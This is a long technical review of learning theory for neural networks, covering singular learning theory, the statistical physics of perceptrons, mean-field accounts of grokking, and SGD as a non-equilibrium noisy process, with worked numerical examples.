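The theory defines the local coefficient only at a minimum of the population loss. Near a saddle, some directions lead downhill, so the volume of parameters with loss at most ε above the saddle doesn't shrink to zero as ε goes to zero. The estimator still returns a number there, which is negative if the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than w*.

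### Is this more than counting parameters?

Sceptics argue that the theory restates an older idea in harder mathematics. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum post, puts the idea in discrete terms. A computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so one can count how many parameter settings produce a given function. If training samples settings with Gibbs probabilities, then among functions that fit equally well, those produced by more settings are more likely, and these tend to be simple. Researchers made similar arguments in the 1990s without algebraic geometry.

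Much of this objection is right. As one reply in the discussion concedes, the volume definition of λ is essentially the same idea and requires only calculus. Resolution of singularities is needed only to compute λ.

A broad-basin argument compares volumes at one tolerance, while singular learning theory also describes how the volume changes with the amount of data. Take the very flat bowl (a² + b²)/10,000 and the crossing valleys a²b². At ε = 10⁻⁴ the bowl has an area of 3.1 and the valleys 0.22, so the bowl looks like the better solution. At ε = 10⁻⁶ both areas are about 0.03, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ the valleys have 13 times as much area as the bowl. Curvature sets the constant c in the volume law, but as ε shrinks, the solution with the smaller exponent eventually has more volume, whatever the constants. The exponent λ also gives the prediction error λ/n, which the volume at a single tolerance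 doesn't provide.

The theory also distinguishes between parameters that compute the same function. Every point on the two axes, where the loss a²b² is zero, gives the zero function, so counting the parameter settings that compute each function can't separate these points. But the central square of side 0.2, with 1% of the total area, contains 18% of the near-optimal area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 55% at ε = 10⁻⁸. The post's author replied that also rounding nearby functions together can reproduce this concentration. That works, but the result depends on the rounding, whereas λ and m describe how the volume changes as the tolerance shrinks.

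Two of the objections are harder to answer. One commenter saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to crossings in particular rather than to broad basins in general. The theorems don't provide one because they concern the Gibbs distribution, so the evidence that λ matters for trained networks has to come from experiments.

The post also objects to the analyticity assumption. An analytic function's values in a small region determine it everywhere, and a function that stays close to it can have quite different singularities. For example, adding a tiny quadratic term to a⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, although the volume looks the same until ε is very small. People disagree about whether real datasets are large enough for such differences to matter. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the large-n limit but argues that the errors at finite n can be very large in high dimensions.

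## Statistical physics of large networks without isolated minima

Singular learning theory keeps the network fixed and lets the amount of data grow. Since the 1980s, physicists have studied the limit in which the numbers of weights and examples go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. They start by calculating the size of the set of all networks that fit the data. Many of their methods come from spin-glass theory, but they use the network's own error on random data as the energy, whereas the p-spin analogy used an energy with random couplings.

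### Gardner's volume

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that classifies an input ξ by the sign of w·ξ. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner asked what share of all weight vectors w would classify P random examples correctly. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, write this share, now known as the Gardner volume, as

Z = ∫ dμ(w) ∏ Θ(yᵢ w·ξᵢ),

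where yᵢ = ±1 is the correct label of example i and Θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 if w fits every example and 0 if it doesn't. The measure μ is uniform over a sphere of radius √N (the spherical perceptron) or over the 2ᴺ vectors with entries ±1 (the binary perceptron). Z is a partition function at zero temperature for an energy that counts errors, and it gives every solution the same weight.

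The solutions of the spherical perceptron fill a region of the sphere. The error count is constant throughout this region, so every Hessian eigenvalue is zero and the Laplace approximation diverges. The exponent in the volume law would be zero, because the volume of near-optimal parameters doesn't shrink to zero. The partition function Z remains finite, however, and falls as the load α = P/N, the number of examples per weight, increases.

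Z depends on the random examples, and its average over datasets can be far from its typical value. For example, if N independent numbers are each equally likely to be 1 or 2, their product averages 1.5ᴺ but is typically about 1.41ᴺ, which is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁹ when N = 1,000. In a binary perceptron with N weights and P = αN examples, each weight vector fits a random label with probability ½, so the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ × 2⁻ᴾ = 2^((1−α)N). This average grows with N for any α below 1, but solutions typically exist only up to α ≈ 0.833. Krauth and Mézard predicted this limit in 1989, and mathematicians have since proved it, as *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) recounts. At α = 0.9, the average number of solutions is 2^(0.1N), but almost every dataset has none.

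Physicists therefore average log Z, using the replica method. It starts from the identity

⟨log Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zˢ⟩ − 1)/s as s → 0.

When s is a whole number, Zˢ is the volume of all sets of s weight vectors that fit the same data. After averaging over Gaussian inputs, the result depends on the vectors only through their overlaps, q_ab = w_a·w_b/N. The integral over sN weights therefore becomes an integral over s(s − 1)/2 overlaps. Its exponent is proportional to N, so for large N the exponent's maximum determines the answer. The last steps are to assume a pattern for the overlaps and to continue the formula from whole-number s to s = 0, which is not rigorous in general. In the simplest pattern, replica symmetry, all overlaps equal the same number q.

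This q is an order parameter, a macroscopic quantity that summarises the state of the system, as magnetisation does for a magnet. It measures how similar two randomly chosen solutions are. For the spherical perceptron, the typical value of (1/N) log Z is the minimum over q of

½ log(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α ∫ Dz log H(z√(q/(1 − q))),

where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x and Dz means averaging over another such number z. Without data, the minimum is at q = 0. As the load grows, the solutions become more alike and q approaches 1. The largest terms are then 1/(2(1 − q)) and −α/(4(1 − q)), which cancel at α = 2. Beyond this load there are typically no solutions, in agreement with Thomas Cover's proof from 1965 that N weights can store about 2N random patterns.

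The replica method uses Laplace's approximation, but for a few overlaps instead of N weights. It has already integrated over the flat directions in weight space, so they cause no infinities. The approximation fails when the exponent becomes flat as a function of the overlaps. Physicists call the load at which this happens the de Almeida–Thouless (dAT) line, and beyond it they need more complicated patterns that break replica symmetry.

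### Learning from a teacher

Training on random labels measures only how much a network can memorise. To study generalisation, physicists use a second perceptron, the teacher, to label the inputs for the first, the student. If r is the overlap between student and teacher, the student misclassifies a new input with probability ε = arccos(r)/π, which is about 14% at r = 0.9.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as noisy enough to produce a Gibbs distribution over networks, and calculated how their average error falls as examples are added. They found that the number of examples n generally has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters N to reduce the error noticeably. For networks with continuous weights and smooth outputs, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of α = n/N. The formula λ/n behaves similarly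 for a regular model with N parameters, where it equals 1/(2α).

Networks with discrete weights can instead jump suddenly to perfect generalisation. A count for the binary perceptron shows why. The number of students with overlap r is about e^(Ns(r)), where s(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + r)/2. Each student agrees with the teacher on all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), so the average number of survivors is

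exp(N[s(r) + α log(1 − ε)]).

At α = 1.2 and r = 0.7, the bracket is about 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07, so exponentially many imperfect students remain. Once α exceeds about 1.45, the bracket is negative for every r below 1, and only the teacher remains. The replica method puts the jump at α = 1.245. The simple count overestimates this threshold because it averages the number of survivors, but it correctly predicts a jump.

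Seung and colleagues found that such approximations work well when the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly, but generally fail when it can't. In that case, the system can also have true spin-glass phases. This fits the experiment by Baity-Jesi and colleagues, who saw glassy behaviour only after shrinking a network to 10 hidden neurons. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, later used some of these ideas to prove bounds that are often much tighter than those from worst-case learning theory.

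### Rare clusters and local entropy

A training algorithm need not find a typical solution, meaning one drawn at random from all solutions. The binary perceptron is an extreme example. Gong and Li proved that at every positive load, almost all solutions are isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution differs in a fixed fraction of the weights. In a typical solution with N weights, about √N examples are only just on the correct side of the boundary. Flipping the sign of one weight moves each of these examples by an amount comparable to its distance from the boundary, so all of them stay on the correct side with probability about e^(−c√N) for some constant c.

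A search that changes a few weights at a time has nothing to guide it towards an isolated solution. Yet Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, noted that several simple algorithms solve the problem up to loads between 0.69 and 0.75, in time almost linear in N. The solutions these algorithms found were not isolated. A random walk that started at one of them and changed one weight at a time could travel a distance proportional to N while staying among solutions.

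To describe these solutions, Baldassi and colleagues counted each one's neighbours. Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from the solution w in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is the average of (1/N) log 𝒩(w, d). They weighted each solution by 𝒩(w, d)ʸ, where y acts as an inverse temperature that favours crowded regions. At y = 0, all solutions count equally.

Suppose there are e^(0.3N) ordinary solutions, each with e^(0.05N) other solutions at distance d, and only e^(0.1N) solutions in a dense region, each with e^(0.2N) others at that distance. A solution sampled uniformly will almost never come from the dense region. At y = 2, each solution is weighted by the square of its number of neighbors at distance d. The ordinary solutions then have a total weight of e^(0.4N) and the dense region has e^(0.5N), so most of the weight is in the dense region.

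With this weighting, the replica calculation gave a positive local entropy at small distances for every load below 0.833. Nearly every weight vector close to the centre of a cluster was a solution. Above a load of about 0.77, the replica-symmetric calculation became inconsistent at some distances. Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the large connected structure breaks up there and the dense cores become hard to find, which would explain why the algorithms stop finding solutions at about 0.75. In the teacher–student version, the solutions found by one of the algorithms generalised better than typical ones, and their error closely matched the prediction for dense regions.

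Mathematicians have since proved parts of this picture. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, showed that at low loads a rare connected cluster of solutions spans almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, studied algorithms that fix the weights one at a time, without revising earlier choices. When only a few weights remain, at most one way of setting them can produce an isolated solution, since two such solutions would be too close together. The algorithm would have to set all the remaining weights correctly, and the probability that it does so goes to zero as N grows, even with unlimited computing time.

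These proofs don't yet cover the best heuristics. At zero margin, the load limit for one-pass algorithms lies between 0.327 and 0.367, about half the load that the heuristics reach. For the wider class of "stable" algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly, the best upper bound on the probability of finding an isolated solution is still about 0.84.

Discrete weights are also a special case, because a perceptron with continuous weights has no isolated solutions of this kind. Baldassi and colleagues found similar clusters in multilayer networks with about 10 million binary weights. These networks misclassified 1.25% of new handwritten digits. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) conjectured that the reasoning also applies to conventional networks, because the results depended little on the number of bits per weight. According to *Learning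 by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), later calculations for one- and two-layer networks with continuous weights showed rare, very wide minima alongside far more numerous narrow ones.

This seriously complicates the thermal analogy. A calculation can give the correct volume of all solutions and still fail to describe the ones training finds, because training reaches a vanishingly small part of that volume. The local entropy corrects for this by weighting solutions differently. Bayes' rule does not require this change, which is justified by its agreement with what the algorithms find.

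### A star-shaped set of solutions

The spherical perceptron becomes a simple model of connected minima if the constraints allow small errors. In this version, called the negative perceptron, a weight vector w is a solution if w·ξ ≥ κ√N for every example ξ, where the margin κ is negative. Each example then excludes less than half of the sphere. The remaining region is not convex, so the shortest path between two solutions may leave it.

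Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, used the replica method to calculate the fraction of violated constraints along such paths. The core of the result follows from elementary geometry. Take two solutions w₁ and w₂ with overlap q and mix them in proportions γ and 1 − γ. The mixture is shorter than √N by a factor

c = √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)q),

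so one has to divide by c to return to the sphere. If w₁ and w₂ both just satisfy the margin κ, the mixture is only guaranteed a margin of κ/c, which is more negative. For two solutions at right angles and κ = −0.5, the guarantee at the midpoint falls to −0.71. Annesi and colleagues found that a typical pair does violate some constraints along the way.

Let w₂ be a more robust solution with margin k₂ > κ. After a small step of size t from w₁ towards w₂, the guaranteed margin is (κ + tk₂)/(1 + tp), where p is their overlap. This stays at or above κ if k₂ ≥ pκ, and the same condition is enough for the whole path. For κ = −0.5 and α = 1, Annesi and colleagues calculated a threshold of k₂ ≈ −0.171, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.34, or an angle of 70°.

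Solutions above this threshold form a central region, or kernel, and a direct path leads from the kernel to almost every typical solution without raising the error. A set with this property is called star-shaped. The direct path between two typical solutions crosses a barrier, but a detour through the kernel avoids it. This resembles the mode connectivity of trained networks.

To test the calculation, Annesi and colleagues used slow simulated annealing to find approximately typical solutions at κ = −0.5 and a message-passing algorithm to find robust ones. Barriers between the two kinds appeared close to the dAT line, consistent with the theory. Solutions found by SGD with cross-entropy loss were more robust than typical ones, and at low loads two independent runs had no barrier between them even on the direct path. When SGD started from two typical solutions, the barrier between them vanished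 within a few passes through the data. The classic perceptron algorithm with a small learning rate found solutions that were less robust than typical ones and were separated from each other by barriers at every load.

The replica calculation is not a proof. It shows only that the expected fraction of violated constraints goes to zero at each point on the path, so a few violations could remain in a large system. The annealing runs were limited to 4,000 weights because their duration can grow exponentially with N. The model also has only one layer and uses random data. In a later thesis, *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, Annesi (2025) extended the analysis beyond the dAT line and found loads at which solutions exist but gradient descent fails to reach them.

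For deep networks, the star shape is a conjecture. Earlier researchers proposed that the solutions SGD reaches form a convex set, up to permutations of neurons. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes the weaker star shape for networks where convexity fails even after permutation, such as many convolutional ones.

### Mean-field theory

The perceptron has no hidden neurons, so it can't learn internal features. Mean-field theory deals with networks that have very many of them. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is an average over its N neurons:

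f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

Exchanging neurons doesn't change this average, so for large N the output depends only on how the pairs (aᵢ, wᵢ) are distributed. Each neuron influences the others only through the output f. In equilibrium, every neuron behaves like an independent sample from a shared distribution. This distribution depends on f and must also produce the same f, so solving the theory means finding a self-consistent distribution.

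The statistical physics of large networks deals with the degeneracy from spare neurons by integrating over the individual weights and tracking only their distribution. As *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out, the leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, which can be explained without a singularity.

Annesi's thesis describes how dividing the sum by a smaller power of N, such as √N, instead of by N lets the network fit the data with only slight changes to each neuron. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, which is called lazy training. For squared error, the loss is then a quadratic function of the weights, with many flat directions if there are more weights than examples. The classical picture of a bowl, extended to a flat-bottomed valley, is therefore correct in this limit, but only because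 the network barely learns any features.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) applied mean-field theory to it. In their main example, the inputs x are random vectors with d = 150 components, and the target is the projection z = w*·x onto a single direction w*, plus a cubic correction, −0.3(z³ − 3z). They trained a network with one hidden layer on this target, using Langevin dynamics with weight decay, until it reached equilibrium.

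In this theory, the probability of a neuron's incoming weights w is proportional to exp(−S), with

S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) [Σ t(x)φ(w·x)]².

Here σ_w² and σ_a² set the scale of the two layers' weights before training, the sum runs over the training inputs, and t(x) is the network's remaining error divided by the noise level σ². The first term keeps the weights small. The second favours neurons whose activity correlates with that error.

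For large d, S becomes d times a function of one order parameter, the projection Φ = w·w*. Its shape depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, so halving the noise σ² has the same effect on u as doubling the data. At small u, the only minimum that matters is at Φ = 0, where neurons ignore the special direction apart from Gaussian fluctuations. At u ≈ 30.2, minima near Φ = ±1 become equally deep. This is a first-order transition, like the condensation of vapour, because the new minima appear at a distance from the old one.

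Some neurons align with w* before others. This reduces the network's error, which weakens the second term of S and makes alignment less favourable for the rest. The result is a mixed phase in which only some neurons are specialised. Rubin and colleagues compare these neurons to droplets in a vapour. With enough data, every neuron specialises.

They tested this on ensembles of 200 networks, the smallest with 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic part of the target at σ² ≈ 0.18. With their settings, the formula gives u = 9,000,000 × (8/700) / (0.18² × 150 × 700) ≈ 30.2, close to the predicted transition. The transition sharpened as they scaled up the whole system, as a phase transition should, and the measured distribution of Φ moved closer to the theoretical one. The theory fit less well just after the transition, where the cubic part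 was still small and finite-size effects were large.

The networks learned the cubic part of the target from 3,000 examples, whereas in the infinitely wide limit without feature learning they would need about 500,000. Rubin and colleagues suggest that neurons first find the special direction from the linear part, then reuse it to learn the cubic part. The researchers have an analytical argument for this but no proof.

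Their second example is addition modulo a prime number P, a standard task in grokking research. For P = 401, the theory predicts a mixed phase between σ² ≈ 0.227 and 0.175, in which the error shrinks by about 30%. The predicted weights follow cosine waves, as Andrey Gromov had found earlier. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for this task, but in the main text they don't report training new networks to test the solution.

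It is less clear how much this explains about grokking. The theory describes how equilibrium changes with noise, data or width, whereas people usually observe grokking as training time passes. A system can remain in its old phase long after a new one becomes favourable, which could account for the delay, but the calculation doesn't give the length of the delay. It also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. In the modular addition example, the training set contains every possible pair of numbers. The evidence is therefore good for a sudden change in what the neurons represent, but weaker for the delay seen in grokking.

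Researchers also disagree about the type of transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that one group interprets grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass, with no phase transition. The paper recommends measuring networks of several sizes, first to rule out a smooth change and then, separately, to determine the order of the transition.

### Whether the thermodynamic limit exists

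Watanabe thinks a theory of large hierarchical networks may have to do without the thermodynamic limit. He compares these networks to Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a large share of the particles collects in a single state. His doubt about the limit does not extend to homogeneous models such as the perceptron, whose output w·x treats all weights alike.

The network in Rubin and colleagues' experiment is a partial counterexample. It has two trained layers and is singular, but a limit exists because the neurons within its hidden layer are interchangeable. So a hierarchical network can contain a large homogeneous population even though its layers play different roles. This argument doesn't apply to a network such as abx, which has one weight in each layer, or to a narrow layer inside a wide network, because neither has a large population to average over.

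The limit also depends on which quantities grow and how fast. Rubin and colleagues increase the width in proportion to a factor β and the input dimension in proportion to √β, while rescaling the noise and the output weights to keep u fixed. With other choices, the same architecture can end up in the lazy regime. It is therefore hard to tell which limit, if any, resembles a given finite network.

The solvable cases cover a limited range of architectures:

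| Network | What grows | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | Weights and examples, at a fixed ratio | Almost all solutions are isolated | Proof (Gong and Li) |
| Negative perceptron | Weights and examples, at a fixed ratio | Star-shaped solution set at low load | Replica method and simulations (Annesi and colleagues) |
| Tree committee machine, whose hidden neurons each see a separate part of the input | Weights, examples and hidden neurons | Maximum load, and a gap between it and what gradient descent achieves | Replica method and simulations (Annesi) |
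| Random hidden features plus one learned direction | Features, input dimension and examples | A minimum amount of data before the direction is learned | Replica method, simulations and digit images (Annesi) |
| One hidden layer, both layers trained | Width, input dimension and examples, with rescaled noise | First-order transition in feature learning | Mean-field theory and trained networks (Rubin and colleagues) |

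For deeper networks, Huang and Deng describe two groups of wide-network theories. In the lazy group, training reduces to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and the theory makes precise predictions. The other group, dynamical mean-field theory, follows the distribution of neurons during training, so it includes feature learning and doesn't assume equilibrium. Whether there is a sharp transition between lazy and feature-learning behaviour depends on the model. Huang and Deng identify the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier. Watanabe's objection is also strongest there, since every real network has a finite width.

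## The view that training never reaches thermal equilibrium

Singular learning theory and the replica calculations describe a Gibbs distribution over parameters. SGD may never produce such a distribution, even when the loss is exactly quadratic, so whether it does is a separate question from the shape of the landscape.

### SGD as a noisy differential equation

A training step with learning rate η and batch size B moves the parameters by −η∇L plus a random error, because a batch gives only an estimate of the gradient. If C(w) is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, the error has covariance η²C(w)/B. Counting each step as a time η gives the approximation

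dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^(1/2) dW.

Langevin dynamics has the same first term, but its noise term is √(2T) dW. The two equations agree only if C(w) = σ²I at every w, with σ² constant. The temperature is then T = ησ²/(2B). Huang and Deng add that the approximation needs a small learning rate, that momentum raises the effective temperature, and that the formula fails for large batches.

Real gradient noise depends on the network's weights. For squared error, the gradient on example i is (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ, which is zero once the network fits that example. A network that fits every example therefore receives no noise and stops moving. Under a Gibbs distribution at any positive temperature, the average loss would instead stay above its minimum.

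The noise also depends on direction. A common approximation takes C to be proportional to the Hessian, C = cH, although Huang and Deng caution that the usual argument for this can be poor in practice. In a bowl, the noise along a direction with curvature hᵢ then has strength ηchᵢ/B, and the parameters settle into a Gaussian with variance

(ηchᵢ/B) / (2hᵢ) = ηc/(2B)

in every direction. The cloud of parameters is round even if the bowl is long and narrow. Its density has the Gibbs form, but for the energy |w|² and not for the loss. Equipartition fails as well, because a direction with 100 times the curvature now holds 100 times the excess loss.

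If the noise and the bowl have different principal directions, the parameters never reach any kind of thermal equilibrium. Take a bowl with curvatures 1 and 3, and noise that is equally strong along both axes, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The distribution of parameters still settles into a steady Gaussian, but the average flow within it circulates around the minimum once every 13 units of time, or every 1,300 steps at η = 0.01. Such a current can't exist in thermal equilibrium, where movement between any two states is equally frequent in both directions. Physicists call a steady distribution with such a current a non-equilibrium steady state.

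Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) gave an early statement of this view in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They proved that SGD minimises the average of a potential plus an entropy term, but that this potential is generally not the loss. For deep networks, they found that the most likely paths of SGD do not resemble Brownian motion around critical points. They attributed this to the shape of the noise, whose covariance matrix had a rank as low as 1% of its dimension. At a given point, the noise therefore pushes the network in only a few of the available directions. The number of examples limits the rank of this matrix, as it does for part of the Hessian.

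Researchers still disagree about the size of rare, large fluctuations. Huang and Deng describe measurements that suggest heavy-tailed noise, which would let the parameters make long jumps. They also describe later work that attributes the tails to other causes, such as the uneven frequency of words in text. In a calculation they report, the escape rate from a minimum follows a power law in the learning rate, rather than the exponential in Kramers' law.

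### Drift along a valley floor

Noise across a valley can move the parameters slowly along it. Suppose a model with parameters x and y makes two predictions, x and xy, and the correct answer to both is zero. The loss is

L = ½x² + ½x²y² = ½(1 + y²)x².

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is 1 + y², so the valley is widest at y = 0. The gradient is zero on the valley floor, but on either side of it y changes at the rate −yx². Any fluctuation in x therefore pushes y towards the widest part of the valley.

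The average push depends on the average of x², which depends on the type of noise. Isotropic noise has the same variance σ² everywhere. Label noise adds a fresh random error with variance δ² to each correct answer at every step. On the valley floor, this produces gradient noise with variance δ²(1 + y²) across the valley and none along it, so its covariance is exactly δ² times the Hessian. In ordinary SGD with clean labels, the only randomness is in which example it picks. The two possible gradients are proportional to (x, 0) and (xy², x²y), and both vanish on the floor.

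| Noise | Average x² | Average rate of change of y | Random motion along the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | ησ²/(2(1 + y²)) | −(ησ²/2) y/(1 + y²) | Yes |
| Label noise | ηδ²/2 | −(ηδ²/2) y | No |
| Choice of example only | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | No |

For η = 0.01 and σ = δ = 1, starting at y = 2, x settles into its steady fluctuations within about 20 steps. With label noise, y then steadily approaches the widest point, halving every 13,900 steps. With isotropic noise, drift moves y by about 0.2 over the first 10,000 steps, while random motion along the valley moves it by about 1. If y is confined to a finite range, its long-run density is proportional to 1/√(1 + y²), which matches the Gibbs distribution. The density at the widest point is only 2.2 times that at y = 2, however low the temperature.

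Ordinary SGD with clean labels behaves differently from both. When it starts at x = 0.1 and y = 2 with a small learning rate, x decays to zero and y stops at about 1.998. The final position along the valley depends almost entirely on the starting point.

### Slow motion on a smooth minimum set

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved a general version of this result. They map each parameter setting to the point on the minimum set that noiseless gradient descent would reach from there. Fluctuations across the valley have no average first-order effect on this point, but their second-order effect moves it by an amount of order η² per step. As η goes to zero, the point's path over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² converges to a diffusion that stays on the minimum set.

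The theorem allows any noise covariance. With isotropic noise, the parameters move randomly along the set while drifting toward a lower logarithm of the product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. With label noise, the random motion vanishes and the drift lowers the sum of these eigenvalues. The example above has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the two quantities are log(1 + y²) and 1 + y². At such small learning rates, crossing between separate basins would generally take a number of steps exponential in 1/η, but this drift lets noise select among solutions without crossing barriers.

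This selection can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for learning. Suppose a linear regression in d dimensions has only κ nonzero true coefficients, and each coefficient is written as u² − v². Label noise lowers a weighted sum of u² + v² over all coordinates. For a given coefficient, u² + v² is smallest when u or v is zero, and it then equals the coefficient's absolute value. Label noise thus minimises the sum of absolute values, a standard way of finding sparse solutions. Li and colleagues proved that it recovers the true coefficients from about κ log d examples, whereas gradient descent started with very large weights needs about d. For κ = 10 and d = 10,000, that is roughly 92 examples compared with 10,000, up to constants.

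The theorem requires a smooth set of minima on which the Hessian has constant rank. To meet this condition in the regression example, Li and colleagues exclude points where any entry of u or v is zero. The sparse solution has many zeros, so the theorem does not cover it, although the drift approaches it. The Hessian has rank n, the number of examples, on the smooth part of the set, but rank at most κ at the sparse solution. The noise therefore moves the parameters towards a point more degenerate than any on the path.

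### Where valleys cross

A theorem from August 2026 drops the smoothness requirement but treats only isotropic noise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion and V is any nonnegative analytic function that is zero somewhere. The process starts on the zero set of V, and β goes to infinity, so the process can't leave that set. Larsson divides the zero set into pieces on which the local learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m are constant. A piece counts as more singular if λ is smaller, or if λ is the same and m is larger.

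For the crossing valleys V = a²b², the valley-floor calculation gives the motion along the a-axis. The curvature across the valley is 2a², and fluctuations in b produce a drift of −1/a towards the origin. Random motion sometimes carries a outward, but the drift grows without limit near the crossing, and the limiting process reaches the crossing with probability 1 and stops there. Starting at a = 1, it reaches the crossing by time 1 with probability 78% and by time 10 with probability 97.5%.

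With V = a⁴b², the two valleys are no longer equivalent. The learning coefficient is ½ on the a-axis, where b = 0, and ¼ on the b-axis. A process that starts on the a-axis drifts to the b-axis, then moves along it without returning.

In the general case, Larsson uses Dirichlet forms. A Dirichlet form is an integral that measures how quickly a random process evens out differences between places, and it determines the process. On each piece of the zero set, the rescaled forms converge to the form of a process that stays on that piece until it leaves the region under study or reaches a more singular piece. This suggests a motion that passes through increasingly singular pieces and ends in the most singular one it can reach without leaving the zero set. Weight decay adds a pull towards smaller weights along each piece.

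Larsson has not proved that the original process converges to this motion, or shown how to join the motions on different pieces into one. The absorption occurs only in the limit. At finite β the process can leave the crossing again along either valley, and the Gibbs weight near the crossing grows only logarithmically. Like Watanabe's theory, the theorem doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks.

The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training sample, where noisy labels usually turn the crossing into a hyperbola ab = θ with a small θ. Isotropic noise still makes the parameters drift in roughly the same direction, because the hyperbola's valley is widest near the old crossing. For positive θ, the widest points are a = b = √θ on one branch and a = b = −√θ on the other.

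### Entropic forces

The finite step size can also cause drift. A single step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg, where g is the gradient. Continuous gradient descent run for a time η moves them by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, where H is the Hessian. Adding (η/4)|g|² to the loss that continuous descent follows cancels the extra term, because the gradient of the addition is ½ηHg. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) averages this correction over batches to get an "entropic loss".

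F(w) = L(w) + γ|w|² + (η/4) E|g_B|²,

where γ is the strength of weight decay and g_B is the gradient on a batch. They call the force from the last term entropic. The average of |g_B|² is the squared full gradient plus the variance between batches, so the term favours parameters at which different batches agree.

In the earlier example, label noise makes this term equal to (ηδ²/4)(1 + y²) on the valley floor, and its slope is exactly the drift in the table. Isotropic noise makes the term constant, so it omits the drift towards the wide part of the valley that the full calculation gives. The entropic loss is therefore a useful approximation for gradient noise that varies along the valley, but it does not replace the differential equation.

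The main consequence of this view is that when the loss L has a symmetry, gradient noise drives training to one point on a curve of equally good parameters. Take a neuron that computes q(w·x), with 100 independent inputs of unit variance, and suppose that only label noise remains at the minimum. Multiplying w by a constant and dividing q by it leaves L unchanged. But the mean squared gradient is proportional to 100q² for the incoming weights and to |w|² for the outgoing weight. The noise leads to the point where the sum of the two is smallest, which is where they are equal, at |w| = 10|q|. Weight decay alone would lead to |w| = |q|.

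Ziyin and colleagues prove that F can keep a continuous symmetry of the loss only if the symmetry preserves the length of the parameter vector, as a rotation does. Exchanging neurons also preserves it, so that symmetry survives. For two layers i and j of a ReLU network, every local minimum of F satisfies

η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ(Wᵢ − Wⱼ),

where G is a layer's mean squared batch gradient and W its sum of squared weights. Without weight decay all layers have the same G, which Ziyin and colleagues describe as an equipartition law. It differs from the thermal one in two ways. The quantity shared equally is squared gradient and not energy, and the shares belong to layers, however many parameters each contains. If weight decay dominates, the layers have equal squared weights instead. With polynomial activations the shares are unequal, and gradients grow or shrink from layer to layer.

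In a two-layer ReLU network trained on images of handwritten digits, the layers and neurons became more balanced as the mean squared gradient fell, but their balance showed no such relation to the loss. The theory keeps only the lowest-order term in the learning rate η, which can't explain why sharpness and the squared gradient rose together late in training in one experiment.

The theory also implies that noise doesn't always favour flat minima. Ziyin and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network with several outputs and found that F selects the flattest solution when every output has the same label noise, but can select an arbitrarily sharp one when the noise is uneven. By their formula, a network that copies two independent inputs to two outputs, with noise variances of 1 and 0.01, ends at a solution whose Hessian eigenvalues add up to 2.3 times the smallest possible sum. This doesn't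 conflict with the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora, because uneven noise is not proportional to the Hessian.

### Memory of the starting point

A system is ergodic if, given enough time, it explores all the states accessible to it and its state no longer depends on where it started. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, studied how ergodicity fails in a solvable model, linear regression with d weights and n random examples, trained by SGD. A linear teacher generates the labels, which contain noise of variance D. They let d and n go to infinity at a fixed ratio ρ = d/n and use dynamical mean-field theory to follow a typical weight through training.

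When ρ = d/n, the ratio of weights to training examples, is below 1, the effect of a small push on the weights dies away. Above 1, a fraction (ρ − 1)/ρ of the effect remains forever. Every gradient is a combination of the n input vectors, so training never changes the weights in the remaining d − n directions. These directions make up (d − n)/d = (ρ − 1)/ρ of the total, so with twice as many weights as examples, training leaves half of the starting point unchanged.

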